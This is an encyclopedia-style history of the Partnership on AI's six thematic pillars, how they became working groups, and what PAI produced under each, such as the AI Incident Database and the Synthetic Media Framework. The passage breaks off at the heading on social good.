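# The Partnership on AI's six thematic pillars

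## How the pillars were adopted and what they said

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that works on the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence. Its members, which it calls Partners, include technology companies, academic bodies, media organisations and civil society groups such as human rights organisations. In spring 2017 PAI divided its subject into focus areas, which it named "thematic pillars". Six had a definite topic: safety-critical AI; fair, transparent and accountable AI; collaboration between people and AI systems; labour and the economy; the influence of AI on society; and AI for social good.

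Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced PAI on 28 September 2016 as the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Research scientists at these companies had begun talking informally about such a body earlier that year, according to PAI's launch material (Partnership on AI, 2016). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind became interim co-chairs. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz said part of the motive was that research on the social and ethical side of AI had fallen behind the technology. Parloff (2016) wrote in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that the companies also seemed to want to calm public fears about AI.

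The founders promised a board with as many seats for outsiders as for companies. They filled it on 27 January 2017, the day Apple formally joined as a founding member. According to PAI's statement, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), six trustees came from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and six from OpenAI (which PAI counted among its nonprofit Partners), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the University of California, Berkeley, the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. All twelve had equal votes, so the companies could not outvote the independent trustees. Funding was less balanced, as the founding companies had pledged an undisclosed sum over several years. The Partnership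 on AI's *About Us*, in a version from about 2021, lists its income as membership dues from for-profit Partners, along with contributions and grants from foundations.

PAI also declared at its launch that it "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". The pledge did not cover its members, and Xconomy pointed out that the companies had plenty of lobbying power of their own. Horvitz still expected that research supported by PAI might show regulators where rules for AI would be appropriate. In April 2018 Terah Lyons, PAI's first executive director, told a committee of the US Congress that PAI was not a lobbying organisation but meant to be a resource to policymakers (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). By 2026 the Partnership on AI's *About Us* stated more broadly that PAI is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation.

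### Tenets, goals and pillars

In its first year PAI published three lists that are easy to mix up.

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* lists eight commitments, all public from the day of the launch, that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold." Most are broad, such as seeing that AI benefits as many people as possible, listening to the public, keeping research open, and making AI systems understandable to people. The sixth is more specific and commits members, among other things, to protecting privacy and opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. Horvitz told Xconomy that during the drafting some companies seemed to have lawyers checking what the words would mean for business, but he did not think anyone felt the final wording was a compromise.

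At its launch, PAI had three goals, each a kind of activity: to support best practices, to provide an open platform for discussion, and to advance public understanding. iClarified's *Apple Joins Partnership on AI as Founding Member* (2017) still listed three on 27 January. By April, *PARTNERSHIP ON AI* (2017), a copy of PAI's website with a letter by Horvitz and Suleyman, listed a fourth, to "identify and foster aspirational efforts in AI for socially beneficial purposes".

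The pillars are subject areas, so one piece of work can relate to a goal, a pillar and a tenet at once. Horvitz gave the example of a doctor who asks a hospital's AI system why it rates a patient as likely to be readmitted. If PAI wrote guidance on how such a system should explain itself, that guidance would serve the goal of sharing best practices, fall under the pillar on fair, transparent and accountable AI, and help members keep the seventh tenet, on AI that people can understand.

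Lyons told Congress that PAI developed the pillars from its tenets and goals, as a guide for its work. PAI needed such a guide. A few days after the launch, McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) noted that PAI's website gave few specifics on how it would proceed and that its events page was blank.

### Dating the list

The pillars most likely date from between April and mid-May 2017. In its January 2017 statement, PAI listed no pillars but promised news of an "initial program of research and activities" soon after the board's first meeting, on 3 February in San Francisco. An April copy of PAI's website, taken from a blog, includes the tenets, the four goals and the co-chairs' letter, but not the pillars. On 16 May, the research institute Data & Society published the whole list when it announced that it was joining PAI. The pillars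 could be somewhat older, since whoever made the April copy may have left something out, but no publication of the list from between January and April has surfaced.

In its announcement of 16 May, the Partnership on AI welcomed 22 new Partners and promised a set of initiatives built around its "core Thematic Pillars", but it mentioned only two of the pillars by name, human-AI collaboration and social good, and those only in passing. Some of the text beneath the headings was already public, however. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre and one of the new Partners, quoted a full sentence from the safety pillar when it announced its own membership.

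How much of the list was new? In September 2016 PAI had named the areas in which its members would do research and recommend practices. Set against the pillars, they match only in part:

| Pillar (May 2017) | Nearest research theme (September 2016) |
|---|---|
| Safety-Critical AI | Trustworthiness, reliability and robustness |
| Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI | Ethics, fairness and inclusivity; transparency |
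| Collaborations Between People and AI Systems | Collaboration between people and AI systems |
| AI, Labor and the Economy | None |
| Social and Societal Influences of AI | Privacy only |
| AI and Social Good | None |

The pillars on labour and social good had no counterpart among the earlier themes. The pillar on social influences corresponded only loosely to privacy, which is a small part of a pillar that also covers democracy, criminal justice and human rights. One theme, interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together), never became a pillar, although PAI kept it in the wording of its goal on best practices.

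PAI's earlier documents had already touched on the added subjects. The third tenet mentioned the economic implications of AI, and the statement of purpose referred to the "influences" of AI on people and society. The April letter was even closer to the pillars. In it, Horvitz and Suleyman worried about disruption to jobs and about how people would share the wealth that AI creates, and they wrote that they had designed PAI partly to apply AI to problems in health, transport, education and science. So by April the co-chairs were treating both labour and social good as central, and the new fourth goal gave social good a formal place.

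In 2016, PAI planned working groups for separate sectors of the economy, such as healthcare and transportation. The pillars instead divide the field by issue, and the same sector appears under several of them. Medicine or public health appears in the text of four of the six.

### Six pillars or seven

Sources disagree on the number of pillars because the list shrank from seven to six. Data & Society counted seven in May 2017, including "Special Initiatives". DeNisco (2017), in *22 companies join Partnership on AI, begin to study AI's impact*, listed the same seven a day later. Heer (2018), in *The Partnership on AI*, counted six, as did PAI's website in about 2021. The other six pillars, which each cover a specific subject, are the same in all four sources.

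"Special Initiatives" was probably never a separate subject. By April 2018, when Lyons described the pillars to Congress, there were only six, but she followed them with a paragraph about work "beyond the specified thematic pillars". In it, PAI offered to support other projects that fitted its tenets and said it was open-minded about their form. This looks like the old seventh item without its heading, though nothing in the testimony connects the two.

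The order of the pillars also changed. In May 2017, collaboration between people and AI systems was third and labour fourth. Heer's list and the later website reverse them, and Lyons put labour first. A plausible reason is that PAI had by then set up its first working groups, on safety, fairness and labour, which are the first three pillars in each of the later lists.

### What each pillar promised

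The fullest text of the pillars is on the Partnership on AI's website from about 2021. Much of it is older. It repeats almost word for word the sentence that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted in 2017 and most of what Lyons read into the record in 2018. Each pillar has a paragraph or two, usually with a benefit, a risk and some statement of what PAI would do about them.

**Safety-Critical AI** concerned fields such as healthcare and transportation, where mistakes can kill people. PAI expected AI to improve results there, cut costs and prevent "thousands of needless deaths". It saw a risk in tools that supplement or replace human decisions, and wanted them to be safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect. It promised to pursue studies and best practices for using AI in such fields. Its examples were all ordinary applications, but the word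 "aligned" could be read more broadly. The Future of Humanity Institute chose to work on this pillar, and pointed to papers it had written with DeepMind on building learning systems that do not resist human interruption.

Under **Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI**, PAI saw the benefit in what software can find in large amounts of data, from medical diagnoses to breakthroughs in education or criminal justice. The risk was that a system would reproduce biases hidden in its data and in its designers' choices. Lyons described the harm more plainly than the website did, saying that such failings can shut whole groups of people out of financial services, jobs and education. PAI called for methods that detect and correct bias and for systems that can explain their inferences. It promised to "pursue opportunities to develop best practices", which is slightly weaker than promising to pursue the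 practices themselves.

The language on **AI, Labor, and the Economy** was softer still. PAI foresaw great value for the economy, but also disruption as automation made some kinds of work less necessary. It wanted the gains to be widely shared and, in the same sentence, wanted competition and innovation "encouraged and not stifled", which added a caution against heavy-handed remedies to the worry about lost jobs. PAI undertook to study the best ways forward and to "play a role in this discussion". It did not mention best practices or suggest that the member companies, which were building the technology, should do anything differently.

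**Collaborations Between People and AI Systems** is the most technical of the six pillars. The stated benefit was AI that strengthens human perception and problem-solving, for example by helping a physician reach a diagnosis sooner or a driver avoid a crash. PAI named no risks explicitly, but readers can infer them from its list of research openings, which included ways to show people how confident a system is in its view of a situation, divide a task between person and machine, and have a system work with people when it is unsure what they want. PAI described all this as an opportunity for research and best practices, without promising to do any of it.

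Under **Social and Societal Influences of AI**, by contrast, PAI wrote much about risk and little about benefit. It listed possible effects on privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights. Its one worked example was software that personalises information and makes recommendations, which can help people but could also manipulate them and sway their opinions, by accident or on purpose. Facebook, Google and Amazon all ran products of this kind. PAI offered only to promote "thoughtful collaboration and open dialogue". The text doesn't show whether the companies' interests influenced so mild a promise, but a firmer one would have affected their business more directly under this pillar than under any other.

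**AI and Social Good**, the last pillar, was about using AI for education, housing, public health and sustainability. PAI saw value in working with governments, charities, scientific societies and private citizens to "promote discussions and catalyze efforts". Some projects would be "moonshots", ambitious attempts to solve deep problems, and others would be small ideas with quick results. PAI named no risks in this pillar, but Lyons warned elsewhere in the testimony that well-meant "AI-for-good" projects can unintentionally harm the communities they are supposed to help.

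These differences affect how easily PAI can be judged by its pillars. On safety and fairness, one can at least check whether PAI later published any best practices. A promise of dialogue is much harder to break, since almost any meeting would keep it. Even the firmer promises came without a deadline or a named product. They were also about what PAI would do as an organisation. Any commitments its members made about their own businesses are in the tenets.

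### The comparison with Asilomar

Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) noted that several of the pillars "hew closely" to principles that a gathering of researchers had agreed on at Asilomar, California, earlier that year. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles, covering research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues.

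The pillars and the Asilomar principles cover some of the same topics. Both include safety. The Asilomar principle that humanity should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates is close to the labour pillar, and the principles on privacy and on protecting civic processes overlap with the pillar on social influences. But nearly every Asilomar principle is a rule about what should or should not happen, while a pillar is a heading with a description under it. No Asilomar principle deals with bias in data, the central concern of PAI's fairness pillar. Five Asilomar principles concern the long term, including catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, and superintelligence. Two others oppose racing, one on safety standards and one on autonomous weapons. No pillar addresses any of these subjects by name.

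The Asilomar principles most closely match PAI's tenets. PAI's first tenet is to seek to ensure that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and the fourteenth Asilomar principle uses the same words. PAI's eighth tenet calls for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists and engineers, while the fourth Asilomar principle calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. PAI published its tenets in September 2016, months before the Asilomar meeting, so if either group borrowed from the other, the Asilomar researchers borrowed from PAI.

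## How the pillars became working groups

In May 2017, PAI's board of directors held a two-day retreat in Chicago and settled on four initiatives to go with the pillars. PAI announced the initiatives on 16 May. Working groups, some for topics and some for economic sectors, would research and write best practices. A Civil Society Fellowship would help people at nonprofits who wanted to collaborate on AI and society. A best-paper award would span several conferences, and a series of AI Grand Challenges would encourage ambitious uses of AI to address long-term social problems.

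### What became of the four initiatives

The award came first, on a smaller scale than the board had planned. PAI sponsored the best-paper prize at the 2018 Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). According to AIES's *Best Paper Award* (2018), two papers shared it, one on making the inner states of a learning system visible to people and one on the dangers of describing AI development as a race. Stephen Cave, who co-wrote the second paper, also represented the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at PAI, though sponsoring a prize does not mean that PAI picked the winners. According to AIES's *Best paper award*, PAI sponsored two prizes at the 2019 conference. The student prize went to Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini for a study of what happens when auditors publicly name companies whose AI products perform unequally. No record of the award at other conferences has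 been found.

The fellowship took longer and changed more. The Partnership on AI's *Call for Applications* (2019) invited researchers from PAI's member organisations and elsewhere to spend six months to two years at its San Francisco office. They could propose their own projects or take up one the PAI community had already identified. The original focus on civil society remained mainly in the funding, which PAI offered to fellows from nonprofit, advocacy and academic bodies. Five researchers, including Raji, took part in 2019, according to the Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020).

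The Grand Challenges series is the hardest to trace. PAI did not mention it in that 2020 letter, which reviewed the previous year's work. The closest match was the fairness working group's "Grand Challenges" project, which was about contests on fairness in AI rather than social problems at large.

That left the working groups, which became PAI's main activity. In *“AI, Labor, and the Economy” Working Group launches in New York City* (2018), PAI called them its "first line of programs". Members would use them to talk frankly, commission research and suggest best practices. The board had planned groups by sector, but PAI formed none in this first round. All five groups it launched in 2018 took their names from pillars.

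### Matching Partners to pillars

Before any working group existed, PAI used the pillars to help describe what new Partners might contribute. When it announced its 22 new members in May 2017, it introduced Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, as a long-standing thinker on human-AI collaboration, and noted that this was one of its pillars. It placed Chris Fabian of UNICEF under the social good pillar. Fabian's team had developed Magic Box, a platform on which companies such as IBM and Google pool data to help with decisions in emergencies.

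PAI chose those labels. The Future of Humanity Institute had picked safety for itself, as the Oxford Martin School's *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017) also reported. PAI gave most new members no label in its announcement. For instance, it introduced the representatives of Salesforce, Intel and SAP by their work on business problems, and Malavika Jayaram of Digital Asia Hub by her interest in how AI's effects might differ in Asia.

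### Choosing the first three subjects

At a United Nations summit in Geneva in June 2017, Francesca Rossi of IBM said PAI had identified issues to focus on over the next two years. In *Stakeholders Collectively Designing Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, Saez (2017) gave safety, trustworthiness and transparency as examples.

On 17 October the Partnership on AI named Terah Lyons as its founding executive director. Lyons had worked on AI policy at the White House, where she helped lead a series of government reports on the subject. Her first tasks included prioritizing the issues within each pillar and establishing working groups. PAI does not seem to have published a ranking of these issues, although the working groups' charters later set some priorities. PAI also added 21 Partners that day, bringing the total to 53, and their representatives met the board in Berlin the following week.

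Heer, a computer scientist who represented the Association for Computing Machinery at PAI, gives the clearest account of what followed. At a meeting in Berlin, partners held wide-ranging discussions organised around the pillars. Those discussions and later surveys of PAI's members led to three working groups, on safety, fairness and labour. *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's timeline for its tenth anniversary in 2026, instead describes Berlin as the meeting that established PAI's core values. Both could be true, but Heer was writing within a year of the meeting and belonged to one of the resulting working groups.

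It is hard to say how much the surveys decided without seeing the questions or results. Rossi's examples from June already pointed towards safety and fairness, so on those two subjects the members may have confirmed what PAI's leaders already preferred. Labour was not among the examples, but the board had shown interest in it. Two of the board's three outside guests in Chicago were the Harvard economist Sendhil Mullainathan and James Manyika, who directed the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's economic research arm.

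PAI did not explain how it generally chose projects until its 2020 letter. There it described the pillars as the "complete spectrum" of projects it might undertake, and said it chose projects based on their timeliness, the perspectives its Partners could bring, and their potential for impact. The letter came more than two years after Berlin, so PAI may have used different criteria in 2017.

### The launches

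The three groups started within about a month of each other in spring 2018. The dates below are the announcement dates listed on PAI's blog.

| Working group | Announced | First meeting | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Labor, and the Economy | 25 April 2018 | New York | Elonnai Hickok (Centre for Internet and Society), Michael Chui (McKinsey) |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI (FTA) | 10 May 2018 | London | Edward Felten (Princeton University), Verity Harding (DeepMind) |
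| Safety-Critical AI | 24 May 2018 | San Francisco | Peter Eckersley (Electronic Frontier Foundation), Ashish Kapoor (Microsoft) |

The labour group drew on more than 25 organisations. The group on fair, transparent, and accountable AI had 70 representatives, according to the Partnership on AI's *“Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI” Working Group launches in London* (2018). By 1 August, when PAI published the charters of all three working groups, they had over 150 members between them (*Working Group Charters*, 2018).

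Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit or university, much as the board divided its seats. In May 2017 Xconomy had questioned how much influence the nonprofits would have, especially where good practice might conflict with the companies' business interests. The co-chair arrangement partly answers that question, since it gave civil society and academia a formal share in leading every group, but it doesn't show who prevailed when members disagreed. Eckersley, one of the co-chairs, later joined PAI's staff as director of research, an appointment the partnership announced on 10 September 2018.

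Members seem mostly to have revised existing drafts, although PAI wrote in August that the groups' members and leaders had generated the charters. The Partnership on AI's *Agenda for Working Group kickoff* for the FTA group set aside 45 minutes to discuss a draft charter and agree on a final version, and another 45 for the co-chairs to present a draft project plan, which members refined in smaller groups. The labour group's *Agenda for Working Group kickoff* gave members more say over projects by having them review several proposals, choose the ones they preferred and elect people to write them up in full. PAI also oversaw the selection of projects and provided money or research help where needed, according to the preface of its *AI, Labor, and Economy Case Studies Compendium*.

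### The safety charter

*Safety-Critical AI*, the charter of the Partnership on AI's safety group, starts with the question of how to ensure that AI and machine learning are safe. The group's more specific questions, several of them as much political as technical, include who defines what it means for a technology to be safe, how developers choose the safety limits and values they build into a system, and how users or regulators should influence that choice. The group also asked which ways of designing and training a system make it safe, how to measure success, and whether measurement could itself motivate others to work on safety. It asked what role there might be for certification and for safety factors, the margins by which engineers make a structure stronger than its expected load requires.

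The topics were more technical and included attacks on machine-learning systems already in use, ways to measure how safe and predictable a system is, the relation between AI and computer security, and human factors (how people behave around the machines they use). The group also planned to promote the collection, labelling and sharing of data.

Under its charter, the group could produce best practices, datasets, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), testbeds (controlled settings for trying systems out) and contests. It could also declare principles, model the risks of particular kinds of AI system, or build a research community through workshops. This list was broad enough to cover almost any output. The charter committed the group to none of it, since every item was something that "could" or "may" happen. There were no deadlines, and the promised roadmap consisted of meetings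 and publications.

The charter still went well beyond the pillar. It kept the pillar's two fields, medicine and transportation, added engineering and computer security, and covered environments where someone might try to make the system fail. It also treated safety as both an urgent short-term question and a "pressing longer-term question", a distinction missing from the pillar. PAI had said in 2017 only that AI tools must be safe, but the charter raised the question of who decides what that means.

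The part of the charter closest to the pillar is a phrase about AI that fits people's ethics and preferences, which the group expanded to cover their "needs, and normative expectations". Most of the rest of the charter was new. Some ideas that PAI had raised on the day of the launch were closer to the pillar. The Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco* suggested a toolkit for engineers who design safety-critical systems and a review of existing systems to find best practices.

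### The fairness and labour groups

Heer, who belonged to the FTA group, summarised its charter as studying how to promote AI that is fair, accountable, transparent and explainable, and developing standards and best practices to reduce the risk of AI undermining equality, due process, civil liberties or human rights. The charter was more legal in tone than the pillar and covered human rights, which PAI had originally placed under social influences.

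The London meeting produced four projects, and the group met again at Princeton in August 2018:

- **Papers** would be three introductory guides, one each on fairness, transparency and accountability. They would offer a way to think about problems in Partners' own work as well as definitions.
- **Case Studies** would collect examples of how organisations can address such problems, and develop a common framework for analysing them.
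- **Grand Challenges** would create contests on these issues or endorse existing ones.
- **Diverse Voices** would look at how under-represented communities could take part in making technology policy. One aim was to advise companies on outreach, because many wanted to use AI ethically but didn't know how to go about it.

At its launch, PAI said the group's goal was a practical toolkit for people who build and use AI. The four projects lean more towards education and consultation. The pillar called for methods to detect and correct bias. None of the projects set out to develop such methods, though a contest might have prompted others to do so.

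Less is known about the labour charter. In its one-line summary, PAI said the group would explore how to minimise the disruption AI may cause to individual workers and their labour markets. The summary kept the pillar's concern with disruption but left out its caution about stifling competition and innovation. The launch announcement was a little firmer than the pillar, because it gave the group best practices to discuss as well as research priorities. In the announcement, PAI acknowledged that people hold many views on what a good outcome for labour would be, and said the group would consider AI's effects "empirically and analytically", which made study its first job.

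### The groups of November 2018

PAI launched two more groups in San Francisco on 15 November 2018, the day after its second annual meeting of all Partners. The group on Collaborations Between People and AI Systems would research how to make AI a tool that effectively assists people. The other had the same name as its pillar, Social and Societal Influences of AI. In *Building a Community of Practice* (2018), PAI promised to post both charters once they were final.

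The social influences group began with a small part of its pillar. PAI said the group would focus at first on AI and the media, including synthetic media (images, audio or video that software has generated or altered). When PAI described the group's work in 2019, it still mentioned only media subjects, such as disinformation and how newsrooms can authenticate what they receive. By then PAI was calling the group an "Expert Group". Its co-chairs were Facebook and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video.

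Within the media, the group started with synthetic media rather than the pillar's own example, the recommendation software that several founding companies ran. The culprit in synthetic media is more often an outsider who makes a fake and spreads it on a company's platform, so this choice may have made cooperation easier for the companies. Convincing fake video was also a new and growing worry, and newsrooms and human rights groups had their own reasons to want help. PAI's announcement gave no reason for the choice.

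PAI's 2026 timeline lists four initial working groups, on fairness, safety, labour and social influences. It leaves out the group on people and AI systems, although PAI launched that group on the same day as the social influences group. The omission is probably an oversight, because the same timeline includes the group's 2019 framework on human-AI collaboration, and the Partnership on AI (2019) described the group as active that September. According to PAI's *PAI Research Promotes Responsible Collaborations between People and AI Systems*, the group had over 30 representatives from technology, academia and civil society.

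AI and Social Good almost certainly never had a working group. PAI announced none in 2018, and its 2020 letter still listed social good as a pillar but described no group or project under it. Some members were interested in the subject. DataKind, a nonprofit that helps other organisations use data science, joined in November 2018 and hoped to connect technology companies with social causes that needed their help. It noted that PAI organised its work by pillar, but did not mention a group it might join.

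The board may have planned to pursue the social good pillar through the Grand Challenges series instead. It described the series as a way to stimulate "aspirational efforts" on pressing social issues, which closely matches the pillar's references to moonshots and society's most pressing challenges. If that was the plan, the pillar lost its main project when the series failed to appear.

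## What the work under each pillar produced

Only some of PAI's products came directly from the working groups. The labour group carried out a set of case studies, and the group on people and AI systems helped write a framework of questions. PAI's staff, fellows and outside experts did much of the rest. PAI's *Research, Publications & Initiatives*, a list from about 2021, does not sort the products by pillar, so matching them to pillars takes some judgement.

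### Safety

The AI Incident Database is a public record of harms involving AI. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began it in late 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes, whereas aviation had become safe by recording and studying its failures. McGregor recalled in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that PAI helped with the early work. The database opened to the public in November 2020, according to its *Blog*. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

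The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain how editors should apply this definition in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An incident must involve a specific event, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, because something outside the system prevented an injury. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count either. Editors do not rule on whether every allegation is true.

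A report is a single source, such as a news article, and several reports can describe the same incident. The AI Incident Database held over 5,000 reports in January 2026, according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026). Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, with 148 incidents added since the start of May, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page later showed number 1697. The true count of incidents may be a little lower because editors merge duplicates.

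These figures are a poor guide to how often AI causes harm. Atherton, the lead editor, noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, searched older local coverage, and added a cluster of Kosovo incidents. The database's growth depends heavily on Atherton, who has contributed 3,336 reports according to the AI Incident Database's *About* page. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, used the database to show that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, but some of that rise could reflect what editors looked for. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents, but they have been reluctant, partly because a written record of harm could be used against them in court.

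PAI's other main safety product, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2021), was for researchers and dealt with when and how to publish new work so that it can benefit people without making misuse or accidents more likely. PAI also built SafeLife, a simulated environment for testing whether AI agents can do a task without causing unwanted side effects.

Under the safety pillar, PAI had promised studies and best practices for using AI in fields such as medicine and transport. The incident database covers both fields, and its additions in mid-2026 included several robotaxi accidents and a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke. But a hospital or carmaker has to draw its own lessons from these records. The publication norms offer guidance on releasing research, not on running an AI system where a mistake could kill someone. PAI therefore delivered more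 on studies than on best practices. The database and SafeLife fit the safety group's charter better than they fit the pillar, because the charter had listed datasets and benchmarks among the group's possible products.

### Fairness

In 2019 PAI published a report on risk assessment tools in US criminal justice. Courts use these tools to estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. PAI found serious shortcomings and concluded that the tools were not ready to be used in decisions to incarcerate people. It set out ten requirements for jurisdictions to weigh heavily before using the tools. In a comment reprinted in PAI's 2020 letter, a Bloomberg journalist highlighted the concern that judges and parole boards often had too little guidance on how to use a risk score or how much weight to give it.

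PAI's publications list described the ten requirements as things to "weigh heavily", but the 2020 letter described them as baseline requirements that jurisdictions had to meet before they continued using the tools. PAI's next move was closer to the letter's position. In 2020 the US Bureau of Prisons was using an algorithm called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic, and PAI took about as firm a position as it has taken on anything in a paper subtitled "Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used".

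ABOUT ML is a method for documenting machine learning systems. A company records how it designed, built and deployed a system, so that others can understand how the system reaches decisions and how people should use it. The Partnership on AI (PAI) started by combining published research and existing practice into recommendations, and released a reference document and a library of resources in 2021. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, the software company Intuit, and Biologit then tried the method. PAI's *2024 Annual Report* listed the reports on these trials under safety, although transparency had been part of the fairness pillar, so the old boundary evidently didn't matter much by then.

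Under the fairness pillar, PAI had called for systems that can explain their inferences. Its researchers looked at how organisations were using techniques for explaining machine learning, and found that these mostly helped the organisations' own engineers. They were much less useful to people who receive a system's output, such as the doctor in Horvitz's example who wants to know why a system has flagged a patient.

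Progress was slower on detecting bias, the pillar's main concern. Partners often told PAI that they did not know when it was acceptable to collect the data on race, gender and other characteristics that they needed to check whether a system treated groups differently. By about 2021 PAI was interviewing people about the problem, and it published guidelines on collecting such data in 2025, according to its review of that year. PAI had promised only to look for opportunities to develop best practices, so it went beyond its promise on fairness with these guidelines and ABOUT ML, though the guidelines took eight years.

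### Labour

The labour group's *AI, Labor, and the Economy Case Study Compendium* (2019) examined how introducing AI affected productivity and jobs at organisations in three industries and three parts of the world. It started from interviews with managers, who may see the effects differently from the workers under them. PAI had promised this kind of study under the pillar, and the compendium contained no demands on AI companies.

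Two years later, PAI went much further in *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021), which proposed that AI companies adopt "shared prosperity targets", commitments to create good jobs and not destroy them. PAI defined a good job as one that is well paid and stable, and gives the worker respect and some power. Companies could adopt the targets voluntarily or under pressure from regulators. PAI modeled the targets on carbon-neutrality pledges. Outsiders would be able to check a company's effect on the number, pay and quality of jobs, much as they check its emissions.

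The proposal responded to the lack of a standard way to test many companies' claims that their products helped workers rather than replacing them. PAI wrote that such claims often came from organisations whose technology displaced workers or put them under invasive surveillance. Its main worry was what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so automation", which eliminates jobs without raising productivity enough to create better ones elsewhere. PAI did not want to slow AI down or rule out automation in general.

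The steering committee for this work included Acemoglu, a policy director from the AFL-CIO (the US trade union federation), and employees of DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their participation did not commit their employers to anything, and PAI stated that the agenda should not be read as the view of any Partner. The agenda largely listed questions that needed answers before the targets could work, starting with how to measure a product's effect on jobs.

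The Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) turned some of this into a procedure. A user reads about the guidelines, carries out a job impact assessment to look for signs that a particular AI system will help or harm workers, and then turns to the recommendations for their group. These are written separately for organisations that create AI, organisations that use it, policymakers, and workers and their unions. The guidelines are meant to reduce the chance that an AI system makes things worse, a more modest aim than that of the 2021 targets, which would have had companies create good jobs. PAI's anniversary timeline mentions no company that has set a shared prosperity target.

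Even so, PAI's work on labour went beyond the study and discussion it had offered in the pillar. The agenda said that AI companies should change what they build.

### People and AI systems

The Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019) contains 36 questions for anyone designing or assessing an AI system that people work with. They fall into four groups: the collaboration, the situation, the AI system and the person. They range from simple questions, such as whether the person knows they are dealing with an AI system, to harder ones, such as how serious the consequences would be if it failed. PAI did not say what a good answer would be. It wanted the questions to start debate within teams and expected people to give different answers about the same product.

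Seven case studies apply the questions to subjects from drawing tools to autonomous vehicles. Claire Leibowicz of PAI wrote the one on virtual assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Leibowicz answered "Not really" when asked whether such an assistant can tell a person how confident it is, but added that the assistant might ask for more detail. PAI had named showing people a system's confidence as one of the research opportunities in the pillar, so the framework identified a gap in this case.

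One weakness of the 36 questions is that none is directly about what the company behind the assistant wants from the arrangement. Leibowicz answered yes when asked whether the human's and the AI system's goals are aligned, since the user wants help and the assistant is there to give it. Yet the same case study raises the worry that the company could store what people say at home.

The same group reviewed 78 articles on trust between people and AI for PAI's *Key Insights from a Multidisciplinary Review of Trust Literature*. The group reported that most authors assumed more trust was better and gave little thought to when people should distrust a system. Fifty of the articles dealt with ways to promote trust. Many authors seemed to reason that if developers explain a system, people will see that it deserves trust and will then use it. The reviewers doubted both steps, because simplified explanations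 had not generally been shown to increase trust and people often use technology they don't trust. They also found too little about trust in the organisations that build AI, though ordinary users may have to rely on that trust when they cannot judge the technology. Members of PAI's community suggested the articles, so the 78 are not a systematic sample of the field.

Both products are the kind of research PAI described as an opportunity in the pillar, but neither contains the best practices the pillar also mentioned. The framework was supposed to come before best practices, on the reasoning that people must distinguish the many ways humans and AI work together before they can say how they should.

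### Social influences

PAI's work on the media began in 2019 with the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that detects manipulated video. Facebook and Microsoft took part. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) described PAI as overseeing the contest. PAI's own account was more cautious, saying that its steering committee on AI and media integrity was involved and that PAI was "helping shape" detection technology.

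The Synthetic Media Framework followed in 2023, with ten founding supporters. It is a set of best practices for organisations that build tools for generating media, use them to create media, or share the results. Supporters had to write a case study on applying the practices to a real example. PAI published 16 of these in 2024, from organisations including Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The first batch dealt with transparency, consent, and the line between harmful and responsible uses. The second dealt with direct disclosure, which means telling the audience, for instance with a label, that an item was made or altered with AI. The last three case studies, from Google and the nonprofits Meedan and Code for Africa, came out in 2025. PAI then counted 18 supporters that had submitted case studies. One of the first 16 was apparently PAI's own, which would explain why the total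 isn't 19.

This went well beyond the dialogue that PAI had offered in the pillar. Companies signed up to named practices and then had to account for them in public. But they wrote the accounts themselves, and a case study doesn't show how the same company handled examples it left out. Neither the contest nor the framework was about recommendation software, the example given in the pillar.

### Social good

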